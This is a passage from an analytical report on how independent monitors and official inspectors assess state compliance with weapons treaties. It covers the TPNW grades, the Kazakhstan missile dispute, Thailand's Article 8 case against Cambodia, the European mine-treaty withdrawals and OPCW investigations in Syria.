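For 2025, the editors found 152 states in line with every prohibition. These were all 99 parties and signatories and 53 non-parties. Another 43 non-parties were not in line with at least one prohibition. Two others, Iran and Saudi Arabia, were of concern because they could develop nuclear weapons.

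| Prohibition | States not in line | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or producing | 9 | The nuclear-armed states |
| Possessing | 9 | The nuclear-armed states |
| Testing | 0 | |
| Transferring | 1 | United States |
| Receiving a transfer | 1 | United Kingdom |
| Using | 0 | |
| Threatening to use | 0 | |
| Assisting, encouraging or inducing | 38 | 33 umbrella states, four nuclear-armed states, the Marshall Islands |
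| Seeking or receiving assistance | 12 | Five nuclear-armed states, seven umbrella states |
| Hosting another state's weapons | 7 | Six umbrella states, the United Kingdom |

"Non-compatible" does not mean unlawful, because the TPNW does not bind non-parties. The Monitor sometimes blurs this distinction, for example by saying that all 33 umbrella states "contravened" an article that none of them has accepted.

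For 2024, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Compliance and compatibility with the prohibitions of the TPNW* listed 150 states as in line with the prohibitions, 45 as not in line and two as of concern. Two changes explain the difference from 2025. Kazakhstan returned to full compliance because Russia apparently did not use Kazakh territory for a long-range missile test in 2025. The editors also stopped counting Armenia as an umbrella state because it had suspended its involvement in the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization.

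The grades can be more definite than the evidence for them. The editors mark Britain and Belarus as non-compatible with the ban on hosting, but also write that nobody has confirmed the presence of foreign warheads in either country. For Britain they cite American budget documents and building work at the RAF Lakenheath air base. For Belarus they cite its president's claim to hold "dozens" of Russian weapons and satellite images of new security features at a depot. The Monitor would probably have called such evidence "indications". The "of concern" label might have fitted better, at least for Britain, whose government neither confirms nor denies that the weapons are there.

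The finding on American transfers to Britain is also open to argument. The United States leases Trident missiles to Britain, but the editors accept that supplying a missile without its warhead is not a transfer. They therefore also base the finding on Britain's warhead, because its design is derived from an American one and Britain imports the re-entry vehicle that carries it. In their view, giving another state detailed enough information to develop a warhead is an indirect transfer. A narrower reading would treat this as assistance. That would remove the only two adverse findings on transfer but leave both states non-compatible on other grounds.

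### Umbrella states and the ban on assistance

Article 1(1)(e) forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The Ban Monitor counts conduct as assistance if it contributes significantly to a prohibited activity and the state knows that it will do so in the ordinary course of events. The contribution need not be essential, but the activity must be under way or soon to begin. Encouragement means persuading or trying to persuade someone to carry out or continue a prohibited activity. A policy document can count as encouragement until the state withdraws it or events make it obsolete.

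The editors apply these definitions to seven kinds of conduct. All 33 umbrella states endorse nuclear doctrines and, in the editors' view, take part in nuclear planning. Fifteen states provide aircraft or other military support, 13 join nuclear strike exercises, 6 help to run bases or storage sites, 5 allow companies to make or maintain key components, and 4 own shares in those companies.

The editors' case is strongest against states such as Belgium and Germany, which store American nuclear bombs and maintain aircraft equipped to drop them. It is weaker against the 17 umbrella states that the editors fault only for endorsing nuclear doctrine and taking part in nuclear planning. Portugal, for example, approved NATO's 2022 strategy document and sits on the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. The editors reason that endorsing a doctrine encourages an ally to keep its weapons. But they also cite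 scholars who consider the planning group largely symbolic, which makes it harder to argue that a seat there influences anyone.

Australia's grade on planning seems the least well supported. The editors acknowledge that Australia has no formal nuclear planning consultations with the United States. They cite its past participation in an American command exercise and add that planning "may also be ongoing in other forums". The evidence on endorsement is stronger, because Australia's 2024 defence strategy states that American nuclear protection is the country's best defence against nuclear escalation.

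Joining the TPNW would not require a state to leave NATO. The editors suggest that a member could add a footnote distancing itself from the alliance's nuclear language, and could stop taking part in nuclear activities.

### Why no statement counted as a threat

The editors read the ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons much more narrowly. A threat must be credible, name or imply a specific target, and come from someone who can order or authorise the weapons' use. A general policy of deterrence does not qualify, although some experts believe it should.

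No statement in 2025 met this test for a threat. After India suspended a treaty on sharing river water, Pakistan's ambassador to Russia said his country would use "both conventional and nuclear" weapons if India cut off the supply. A Pakistani minister spoke of 130 missiles kept for India. The editors would have counted these statements as unlawful threats if officials with authority over the weapons had endorsed them, but could not establish that any had. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of a Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation. The editors discounted this because Medvedev no longer has any practical power over Russia's weapons.

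Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, reportedly told a private dinner in Florida that if Pakistan were going down it would "take half the world down with us". The editors quote the remark in their chapter on use but do not consider it in the chapter on threats. It deserved more discussion, because Munir is much closer to the decision to use nuclear weapons than an ambassador is. The editors could have excluded it on the grounds that he named no target and the account is second-hand.

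The narrow reading avoids treating every hostile speech as a breach. It has little effect on the overall result, since all nine nuclear-armed states are already classified as non-compatible because they possess the weapons.

### Kazakhstan and the missile at Sary-Shagan

On 11 April 2023 Russia launched an intercontinental ballistic missile from its Kapustin Yar test site. The training warhead hit a mock target at Sary-Shagan, a range that Russia leases in Kazakhstan. According to Rosa Hernández's *Russian ICBM Test Raises Questions for Kazakhstan* (2023), the Russian defence ministry said the launch had confirmed technical solutions for new strategic missiles. Kazakhstan was a party to the TPNW and one of its leading advocates.

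The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2019) describes two criticisms of Kazakhstan, that it relied on Russia's nuclear protection through their alliance and that it let Russia test missile defences on its land. The Ban Monitor does not accept the first criticism, because the alliance has never adopted a nuclear policy and Kazakhstan has promised in a regional treaty not to assist nuclear weapons programmes. On missile defence, Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces and a contributor to the 2026 edition, said in 2023 that such tests might comply with the TPNW. He considered intercontinental missiles different because they are "very much dedicated" to delivering nuclear weapons.

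A day after the launch, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor published *Is Kazakhstan assisting Russia's nuclear-weapons programme?* (2023). It argues that the treaty's ban on developing nuclear weapons covers test flights of missiles meant to carry them, so a state that allows such a flight to end on its territory is assisting development. The Monitor also asked whether Kazakhstan had approved the test, had objected without success or had not known about it.

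The last possibility is unlikely. Rosa Hernández reported that under the lease, the two governments agree on annual plans and testing schedules. Russia had also announced the previous December that it would launch eight intercontinental missiles in 2023, from Kapustin Yar and one other site.

Kazakhstan replied that it remained in full compliance. Its embassy in Brussels said that nobody had placed, tested or used nuclear weapons "or their indivisible parts" on its territory. Kimball (2023) reports in *An Early Test for the TPNW* that officials argued that the treaty bans testing nuclear weapons but not missiles, and that the launch would be a breach only if the treaty explicitly banned delivery systems.

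This argument has some merit. The TPNW does not define a nuclear weapon, but the Central Asian treaty that Kazakhstan helped to create does, and its definition excludes any means of delivery that is separable from the weapon. The embassy's phrase about "indivisible parts" seems to echo that definition. But it is only a partial answer to the charge, because testing a missile built to carry nuclear warheads can still help a state to develop its nuclear arsenal, even if the missile is not itself a nuclear weapon.

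Kimball thought the launch was inconsistent with the treaty's purpose, "if not also the letter". He proposed that the parties set up a working group to define "assistance", and suggested that Kazakhstan use the lease's amendment clause to exclude tests of nuclear-capable missiles.

Russia tested another long-range missile at the range in April 2024, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Kazakhstan* lists the country as non-compliant on assistance for that year. Kazakhstan continued to deny any breach. The Monitor returned it to "compliant" after a year without a test, but the dispute remained unresolved. Russia has been building another test base in Siberia, which could make the dispute less important in practice.

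The editors apply the same rule to the Marshall Islands, where the United States sent unarmed intercontinental missiles in February, May and November 2025. The country has no nuclear-based defence policy and appears among the 43 only because of these tests.

### Reading "assist" more narrowly

Kazakhstan's argument concerns what counts as a nuclear weapon, while other governments have tried to limit what counts as assistance, mostly under earlier treaties. When Australia and Canada joined the Mine Ban Treaty, both declared that merely taking part in military operations with a non-party that uses mines would not be a violation. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions goes further. It lets parties cooperate militarily with non-parties that might use the weapons, but they may not request such use where the choice of munitions is within their exclusive control.

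The TPNW has no equivalent of Article 21. One interpretation is that its negotiators, who knew the earlier treaties, did not want the exception. Another is that ordinary cooperation needs no exception because it is not assistance. The Ban Monitor takes a position between the two. It accepts alliances, joint exercises and visits by aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, unless their purpose is clearly nuclear.

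The Monitor takes a broader approach to companies. Its editors hold Spain responsible for assisting France's nuclear weapons programme partly because Airbus, which helps make French missiles, has an international office in Spain. They also count Spain's 4.08 per cent stake in Airbus as significant ownership, though they acknowledge that there is no fixed percentage threshold.

These choices affect how many states are classified as non-compatible. Of the 43 in that category, 27 (26 umbrella states and the Marshall Islands) are listed solely because of Article 1(1)(e). If approving alliance documents and attending planning meetings did not count, the total would fall by 17 to 26. If Kazakhstan's reading were also accepted, the Marshall Islands would drop out too.

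Most umbrella governments have little reason to argue for a narrower reading, because they reject the treaty. In 2025, 31 of the 33 voted against the UN General Assembly resolution supporting it. The reading matters more to parties with nuclear-armed neighbours and to any ally that might want to join.

### Funding and staff

The 2026 edition acknowledges funding only from Austria's foreign ministry. Austria is one of only five European parties to the TPNW and among its leading supporters, so it has an interest in seeing parties graded well and opponents graded badly. A single funder also has more potential influence than the long list of donors behind the Monitor. The editorial team includes campaigners Tim Wright and Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promotes the treaty, and Timmon Wallis of NuclearBan.US.

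Kazakhstan's case suggests this has not stopped the editors from criticising the treaty's supporters. The edition that graded Kazakhstan non-compliant came out on 4 March 2025, while Kazakhstan was chairing a meeting of the treaty's parties in New York. The warhead estimates are less exposed to political pressure, because FAS produces them and they have been checked against official disclosures for one country. Any bias is more likely to affect emphasis. For example, calling Europe "a major obstacle" to the treaty's progress reflects a campaign's aims as well as a count of states.

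Limited staff time may be a greater problem than the source of the money. Norwegian People's Aid sought five to ten consultants for the 2022 edition, for up to 400 hours each, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records. That is at most 4,000 hours, or about 20 for each of the 197 states, not counting the organisation's own staff. Nuclear-armed and umbrella states presumably take up far more of that time than other states, so errors about countries that get less attention could go uncorrected for years. The Monitor asks readers to help keep each country's profile up to date.

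## What governments do with the findings

The campaign times each Monitor report for the diplomats who will use it. The 2025 landmine report came out on 1 December, the first day of the yearly meeting of the Mine Ban Treaty's parties, as Mines Action Canada noted. The 2026 cluster munition report came out on 8 September, six days before a review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions opened in Vientiane, Laos. A launch during the meeting attracts journalists, but a delegation that first sees a finding on Monday may struggle to get instructions from its capital before the meeting closes on Friday.

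### How findings reach a treaty meeting

Governments can raise findings from the floor under the compliance item at Mine Ban Treaty meetings. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance, a small group of parties, also uses this item to report on its talks with governments suspected of violations. Its reports are mildly worded. In June 2024 it wrote that it "appreciates Ukraine's engagement" over the mines at Izium and hoped to resolve the matter as soon as possible, in the months before a review conference that November. The conference ended without a result from Ukraine's inquiry.

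Much of the contact is private. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines interviewed Ukraine's delegation about the inquiry, and one of its campaigners approached the Polish delegate in June 2025 about Poland's plan to leave the treaty. Governments also give information to the campaign. Thailand gave it a copy of its complaint against Cambodia in August 2025, and in October the Thai ambassador in New York told it that Cambodia had replied.

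Governments can give a first response quickly when a finding is in the news. Ukraine's foreign ministry responded to Human Rights Watch's report on Izium the day it was published in January 2023, promising that the authorities would study it. Judging by the case number Ukraine later gave, prosecutors opened a file that year, but the other parties did not hear of it until June 2024.

Governments' criticism of mine use depends heavily on who the user is. The campaign lists 46 countries, besides Ukraine, that have condemned or expressed concern about Russia's use of mines since March 2022. They include the five states that later left the treaty, and the United States, which later sent mines to Ukraine. In the same passage, the campaign names no government that criticised Ukraine. The obvious reasons are that Russia invaded and has used far more mines. But of the two, only Ukraine is a party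 to the treaty, so governments have criticised conduct the treaty does not cover more than a breach of it.

### The first use of Article 8

On 4 December 2025 the Delegation of Thailand (2025) told the other parties that Thailand was the first to use Article 8. In a separate statement that day, the delegation (2025) thanked the compliance committee for consultations under the article's first paragraph, so its claim to be first must refer to the formal steps that begin with a Request for Clarification.

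| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | Thailand requests clarification through the UN Secretary-General, as four days of fighting begin |
| 15 August | Thailand presents its evidence to 40 diplomats in Geneva |
| 22 August | Thailand sends further information at the Secretary-General's request |
| October | Cambodia's reply reaches Thailand |
| 1 December | Thailand rejects the reply and asks about two new incidents |
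| 5 December | Thailand asks for help in setting up a fact-finding mission |

Cambodia's reply came more than 28 days after both Thai letters, but the treaty's time limit runs from the day the accused state receives the request, and that date is not public. Before replying, Cambodia had already denied the accusation on 22 August, when a senior minister, Ly Thuch, met online with the treaty's president and the compliance committee, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Reaffirms Commitment to Ottawa Convention* (2025).

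Thailand's foreign minister told the meeting on 5 December that seven Thai soldiers had lost legs and that observers from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, had confirmed that the mines were freshly laid (Phuangketkeow 2025, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Sihasak Phuangketkeow*). He also cited a video of Cambodian personnel training with PMN-2 mines. He did not cite the Monitor, whose report, published four days earlier, recorded the mine-laying only as an allegation. This case, the only formal one in the treaty's history, therefore rested on evidence from a government and a regional body.

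In the Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority's *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8* (2025), Cambodia answered that it had laid no antipersonnel mines since joining the treaty and called for a cooperative investigation. The Thai minister, quoted in The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines* (2025), said Cambodia's delegation objected when Thailand showed visual evidence, arguing that explanations should be verbal, but the chair ruled that parties could present evidence in any format. He added that Cambodia had shown interest in a joint investigative committee, though he could not tell whether it was sincere or stalling.

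Thailand asked for the Secretary-General's good offices, which under the treaty serve to help obtain a clarification. It did not seek a vote of the parties to send a fact-finding mission, the strongest tool available. A mission arranged through his good offices would probably need Cambodia's consent. The minister said he wanted to depoliticise the issue. He may also have doubted he would win a vote, because Cambodia is one of the most heavily mined countries in the treaty and had hosted its review conference a year earlier.

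The two countries continued their ordinary treaty business. Two days before the minister's speech, Thailand had joined the other parties in giving Cambodia five more years to clear its mines. *Statement by Gen. Rangpiracht Yamkaesorn* (2025) records Thailand's regret that the decision ignored commitments the two countries had made to each other.

Fighting broke out again that month. Mine Action Review's *Thailand* records that Thailand also took its accusation to the UN Security Council. According to Mine Action Review's *Cambodia*, the ceasefire at the end of December committed both sides to cooperate on demining, but talks produced no agreement allowing survey or clearance of the border to resume. On 29 July 2026 a Thai soldier lost a foot during a technical survey. RANE's *Thailand and Cambodia Maintain an Uneasy Ceasefire* (2026) reported that he was the thirteenth to lose a limb since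 the conflict began, and the Thai army called the blast an accident.

In September 2026 Thailand was still accusing Cambodia at the UN General Assembly. Thai PBS World's *Thai envoy urges Cambodia to honour ceasefire, stop border provocations* mentions no fact-finding mission in its account of the speech, and two months later the Monitor still had not confirmed who laid the mines. The procedure had obliged Cambodia to answer and given both governments a public hearing, but it had not established what happened.

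### Admissions

Governments seldom admit to using a banned weapon, and when they do, the admission tends to do them little harm. Yemen is the clearest example among the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty. In November 2013, after press reports and an investigation by Human Rights Watch, the prime minister's office acknowledged a violation of the treaty during the 2011 uprising, when the Republican Guard had laid mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. President Ali Abdullah Saleh had lost power by then, so the new government was admitting to a breach by the old one.

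Thailand risked little when it apparently admitted in 2025 that it had fired cluster munitions into Cambodia, because it had never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions and so broke no duty under it. Mines Action Canada's summary of the 2026 report names Thailand as a user but records no new acknowledgement before the Vientiane conference.

Cambodia pressed the point at that conference. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Condemns Use of Cluster Munitions* (2026) reported that Ly Thuch condemned the weapons on the opening day. Two days later, at a side event, his delegation presented research by Cambodia's mine action centre, which had identified three types of submunition left by Thai attacks in July and December 2025. According to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Urges International Support to Clear Thai-Dropped M-Series Cluster Bomb Remnants* (2026), the remnants had already caused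 ten casualties. Neither country has joined the convention, so Cambodia could not formally request clarification and instead asked for money and technical help with clearance.

### Breaches that last for years

Greece has been in breach of the Mine Ban Treaty since 2008 because it missed the deadline for destroying its stockpile. Nobody, including Greece, disputes this. In 2019 the parties adopted an action plan that urges any state in this position to present a plan with dates. The campaign wrote in 2025 that Greece had made little progress since its deadline and that there was no clear sign of significant progress soon.

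Publishing findings puts pressure on a government mainly by revealing something new or by embarrassing it. The facts about Greece's stored mines are already public, and the mines attract little news coverage because they injure nobody. The parties could ask Greece to meet a new deadline, but there would be no penalty for missing it.

The facts are less well established in Mali's case than in Greece's. The Cluster Munition Coalition says the cluster munition use reported in Mali in 2026 needs further investigation, but if Mali's government investigated, it would be examining its own army and its Russian partner. Another party to the convention could send Mali a request for clarification, which Mali would at least have to answer.

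### Ukraine suspends the treaty

Until the summer of 2025, Ukraine responded to findings about its mines by insisting that it complied with the treaty, as its delegation did at a meeting in Geneva in June. On 18 July it notified the UN that it had decided to suspend the treaty's operation. It could not leave the treaty as its neighbours were doing, because the withdrawal of a state at war does not take effect until the war ends.

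The bill that explained the decision cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state escape a treaty, under narrow conditions, after a fundamental change of circumstances. Its drafters argued that Ukraine had accepted the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. They said Russia's invasion had removed that basis.

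The campaign rejects the argument, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch. Its best point is that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention excludes changes the parties foresaw, and the parties to this treaty foresaw war. They undertook never to use mines "under any circumstances", and the withdrawal clause expressly deals with states at war. The campaign also claims that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Article 62 during armed conflict. This overstates Article 73, which only leaves open how an outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty.

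A few states objected formally. Switzerland's government decided to do so on 15 October 2025, according to the trade publication Counter-IED Report. The objections do not seem to have influenced Ukraine, since the 2026 landmine report still found it using and producing mines.

Before Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Treaty in July 2025, a video of a Ukrainian drone dropping mines contradicted the government's statements. After the suspension, the same video was consistent with declared policy, and the argument shifted from whether Ukraine was using mines to whether that use was legal.

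### Six withdrawals

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing a worse security situation and the need for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, though he said his country faced no immediate military threat. The five countries' withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

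These governments did not disagree with the Monitor about the facts. They had voted for the treaty's yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines. Nobody accused them of hiding anything, and they announced their plans openly.

If anything, the published evidence favoured staying in the treaty. The 2025 landmine report collected earlier assessments by the armed forces of three of the countries. Finland's armed forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's advised against leaving in January 2024. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued that mines do little against mechanised infantry, that other weapons achieve as much, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up many soldiers in peacetime. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could be defended without withdrawing, three months before his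 minister recommended withdrawal. Finland reviewed the question again in early 2025 but did not publish the result, so the military assessment there may have changed.

After the announcements, appeals came from 101 Nobel laureates, the UN Secretary-General, the president of the Red Cross and more than 80,000 people who signed a petition. At least 22 parties expressed concern, several of them at a meeting that ended on 20 June. No government reversed its decision, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania deposited their notices a week after the meeting.

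A monitor can show that a state's conduct falls short of its promises. The state can close that gap by withdrawing a promise instead of complying with it, and it can then change its conduct without breaking any rule. The remaining pressure comes from the consequences of leaving, such as criticism from allies. Several neighbours evidently found those consequences bearable once they could leave together.

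The threat from Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals either, because Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Norway was among the states that expressed concern about the withdrawals, and it hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty in 1997. Lebanon joined during a conflict, in the same period that the five states left.

### American policy and the companies

Published findings probably have less influence on states that never joined a treaty, because those states can't be accused of breaking it. Votes on the yearly UN General Assembly resolution in support of the Mine Ban Treaty suggest that non-parties have moved little. In 1997, 142 states voted for it and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted for it, 14 abstained and Russia voted against. The campaign counts 13 states that have consistently declined to support the resolution, including Russia, the United States,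 India, Pakistan and both Koreas. These 13 states hold most of the world's remaining mines.

Even a vote for the resolution can be misleading. Myanmar has voted for it since 2022 while its army laid mines across the country, but its UN ambassador is loyal to the government the army overthrew. The campaign points out that more than a dozen states joined the treaty after voting for the resolution several years in a row. Its list includes Estonia and Finland, which have since left the treaty.

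The United States is the best-documented case. It has had a moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines since October 1992, more than six years before the first Landmine Monitor report. Later policies changed with the president, tightening under Barack Obama and Joe Biden and loosening under Donald Trump, most recently in December 2025. This sequence can be explained without the Monitor's reports.

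Biden set aside even his own landmine policy because of the war in Ukraine. Days after he announced the first transfer of mines to Ukraine in November 2024, campaigners protested against it at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia. His administration announced a second transfer within a week of the protest.

There is still some evidence that the treaty, if not the Monitor, shaped American policy. Biden's 2022 rules promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside the Korean Peninsula to do what the treaty prohibits, using words from the treaty's first article. His administration had rejected the treaty but used its text to define what the country should not do, and it later broke that rule publicly.

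Companies have been easier to influence than governments, since a manufacturer can lose customers and investors over a product that brings in little money. In 1997 Human Rights Watch published a list of 47 American companies that had made components for antipersonnel mines. Seventeen of them agreed to stop, and they may have been the ones with the least business to lose.

Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would end production. Investigators had repeatedly found its bombs in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition dropped them. That spring, the US government had held up further deliveries to Saudi Arabia. Textron blamed falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get. Field evidence may well have contributed to that climate, but it affected the company through its customer and its government.

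A company's exit from cluster munitions does little to bind a state. In Israel, Elbit Systems, a listed company with foreign investors, gave up the weapons, but the later American order went to state-owned Tomer, which has no outside shareholders for campaigners to lobby.

### Does monitoring influence states?

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price argued that campaigners changed what governments thought they wanted. They linked mines to an older rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which moved the burden of proof onto anyone who defended mines. On this view, a yearly report matters because it keeps the burden there. A state that uses mines has to deny it, as Cambodia did, excuse it, as Ukraine did, or stay silent.

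Adam Bower extended the argument to states outside a treaty in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He argues that a treaty can change expectations even among major powers that refuse to join, so that they limit their conduct and justify exceptions in the treaty's terms. The wording of Biden's policy fits this well, but Russia's use of at least 13 types of mine in Ukraine does not.

Mary Wareham, who leads the Monitor's ban policy team, argued in a 2008 essay, *Evidence-Based Advocacy*, that reliable research gave campaigners standing with governments and that governments came to use it. She has an interest in that conclusion, but it is easy to check that governments use the research, since diplomats quote the reports. However, a government can use the reports without changing course, for example by citing the Monitor against a rival while ignoring its findings about the government's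 own conduct.

Sceptics argue that compliance partly reflects which states choose to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that the agreement works. Jana von Stein found in 2005 that much of the apparent effect of accepting currency obligations under the International Monetary Fund came from the kind of state that chose to accept them. Neither work is about mines, but both apply to the Mine Ban Treaty. Many of its parties say they never had a stockpile to destroy, so they could comply with that rule without having to do anything.

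The withdrawals partly support the sceptics. The Finnish, Estonian and Latvian forces all said they could do without antipersonnel mines, which suggests that keeping the promise required little sacrifice. Governments dropped it when they began to value the option of using mines more. But the small sacrifice alone does not explain why they left a treaty that their own commanders said they could live with. The ministers seem to have wanted the freedom to choose and to send Russia a signal, political benefits that a list of military needs does not include.

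Separating the effect of monitoring from states' existing willingness to comply would normally mean comparing monitored states with similar unmonitored ones. That is impossible here because the Monitor has covered every state since its first edition. Comparing states over time does not solve the problem, because the first report appeared within months of the treaty's entry into force and any later improvement could be due to the treaty or the monitoring. The treaty also brought money for clearance and destruction, and the wars in which many of the mines had been used were ending.

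The most convincing evidence that monitoring influences governments would be a government that dropped an announced plan after a monitor publicised it, without a new order from an ally or a change of leadership to explain the decision. There are hardly any such cases on record. One possible test is the American plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine partly through a Bulgarian company. Bulgaria is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. If it stops the shipment after other parties raise the Monitor's footnote, that would count in favour of monitoring, though Bulgaria's own lawyers could have reached the same conclusion from the notice itself.

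## What inspectors with access can do that monitors cannot

Thailand and Cambodia have argued for more than a year about who laid the mines on their border, and no one with the right to enter both armies' positions has examined the evidence. The bans on chemical and nuclear weapons do have inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA inspects nuclear material.

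| Job | The Monitor and the Ban Monitor | OPCW and IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Public records, questionnaires, images, press reports; every state | Confidential declarations, member states' intelligence, public sources; mostly parties |
| Checking with access | Only where a host agrees | Inspections by right, if the state opens the gate |
| Attributing an act | Whenever public evidence allows | Only with a mandate from member states |
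| Judging against the law | Their own verdict on any state, with no legal effect | Inspectors report facts and member governments decide |
| Responding to a breach | Publicity | Member governments can suspend a state's rights or go to the UN Security Council |

Monitors are freer than inspectors to judge whether states comply. The Ban Monitor's editors grade every state, whereas the OPCW's investigators in Syria have no authority to make final findings of non-compliance (OPCW 2026). Inspectors have the advantage in the other tasks, but they often need a government to act first. For example, any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

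### Chemical weapons in Syria

On 7 April 2018, chlorine gas killed 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Residents filmed the bodies and a yellow gas cylinder on the roof above them. Within days Bellingcat, a group that investigates from public sources, judged that a government helicopter had very probably dropped the cylinder and that it had most likely held chlorine. Nearly five years later, the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the same, and also that the helicopter belonged to an elite unit called the Tiger Forces and had dropped two cylinders (OPCW, 2023).

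The outsiders were therefore right about who carried out the attack and how. They had weaker evidence about the chemical, because a video can show foam at a victim's mouth but not what caused it. The US government said at the time that some information also pointed to sarin, a nerve agent. An OPCW fact-finding mission reached the site that month and found no evidence of sarin in its samples.

Al-Bab (2018) reports that 86 of the mission's 129 samples were environmental, such as soil and building material, and that inspectors collected all but five of these themselves. They sealed each one on camera in front of Syrian officials, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW watched laboratory staff unpack them. This record of who held a sample at every stage, called the chain of custody, stops the accused government from claiming that somebody swapped the evidence. A campaigner who receives soil from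 a resident cannot offer that assurance. The 43 blood and other biomedical samples had a less complete chain of custody because they came from people who had left Syria.

The findings were still disputed. In 2019 a man using the name "Alex", reportedly a member of the Douma team, claimed that most of his colleagues considered the reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". Al-Bab (2019) notes that he made no public statement and that sympathetic third parties passed on his claims. A second OPCW team later reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and still concluded that the weapon was chlorine (OPCW, 2023). Official findings can also be wrong, but the seals and laboratory records at least gave critics and defenders specific evidence to argue about.

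The fact-finding mission to Douma could not identify who had carried out the attack, because such missions had a mandate only to confirm whether a chemical weapon had been used (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*). A joint UN–OPCW body named perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal. In the OPCW, where Russia has no veto, members then created their own Investigation and Identification Team (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

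Syria refused to let this new team in, so for years the team had almost as little access as Bellingcat. Its latest report concerns Kafr Zeita, where a cylinder landed near a hospital in a cave system on 1 October 2016 and injured 35 named people. The team began investigating the incident in 2024, and witnesses struggled to remember details after so long. The Syrian government did not answer the team's questions.

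The team did have the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept in storage since April 2017. Its experts tested whether somebody had staged the attack by planting an old cylinder. They looked for chemical changes that chlorine causes in paint and in the brass of a valve, and simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to compare a fall from the air with other explanations. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama had dropped the cylinder. By then the Assad government had fallen, and the new one had handed over documents and offered unrestricted entry. The investigators still did not visit Kafr Zeita, partly for security reasons and partly because they expected to find little there after nine years.

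The team's main advantages over outside investigators were therefore physical evidence in secure custody, a network of approved laboratories and official standing. Its reports go to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and its evidence goes to a UN body that prepares criminal cases. Rudaw reported that after the team's first findings, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done so to any member. But the team can't compel anyone to hand over evidence.

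Outsiders covered far more attacks than the OPCW team, whose five reports cover seven. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin research group, counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria and attributed about 98 per cent to the government. The institute could show that the attacks formed a pattern, and argued that Assad had used them to win ground. But the OPCW could make a case about single attacks that would stand up better in court.

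Neither group could see what Syria still had in storage. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW suspected there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). For eleven years, inspectors had a treaty right to look for these sites, but Assad's officials obstructed them. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors visited several suspected sites and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents.

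Syria's mission to the OPCW reported finding 54 bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 munitions like those fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013, and announced 18 arrests, according to the news site Arab 48. The new government gains from incriminating the old one, so the OPCW needs to confirm for itself that the weapons match. If it does, the finds would support earlier conclusions about who carried out both attacks.

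By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, and the OPCW had confirmed it (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). The inspectors had the same legal powers as in 2013 but were now dealing with a different government.

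### Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, described two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington (NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012)). The group wanted to bring down Iran's government, so its claims alone were poor evidence.

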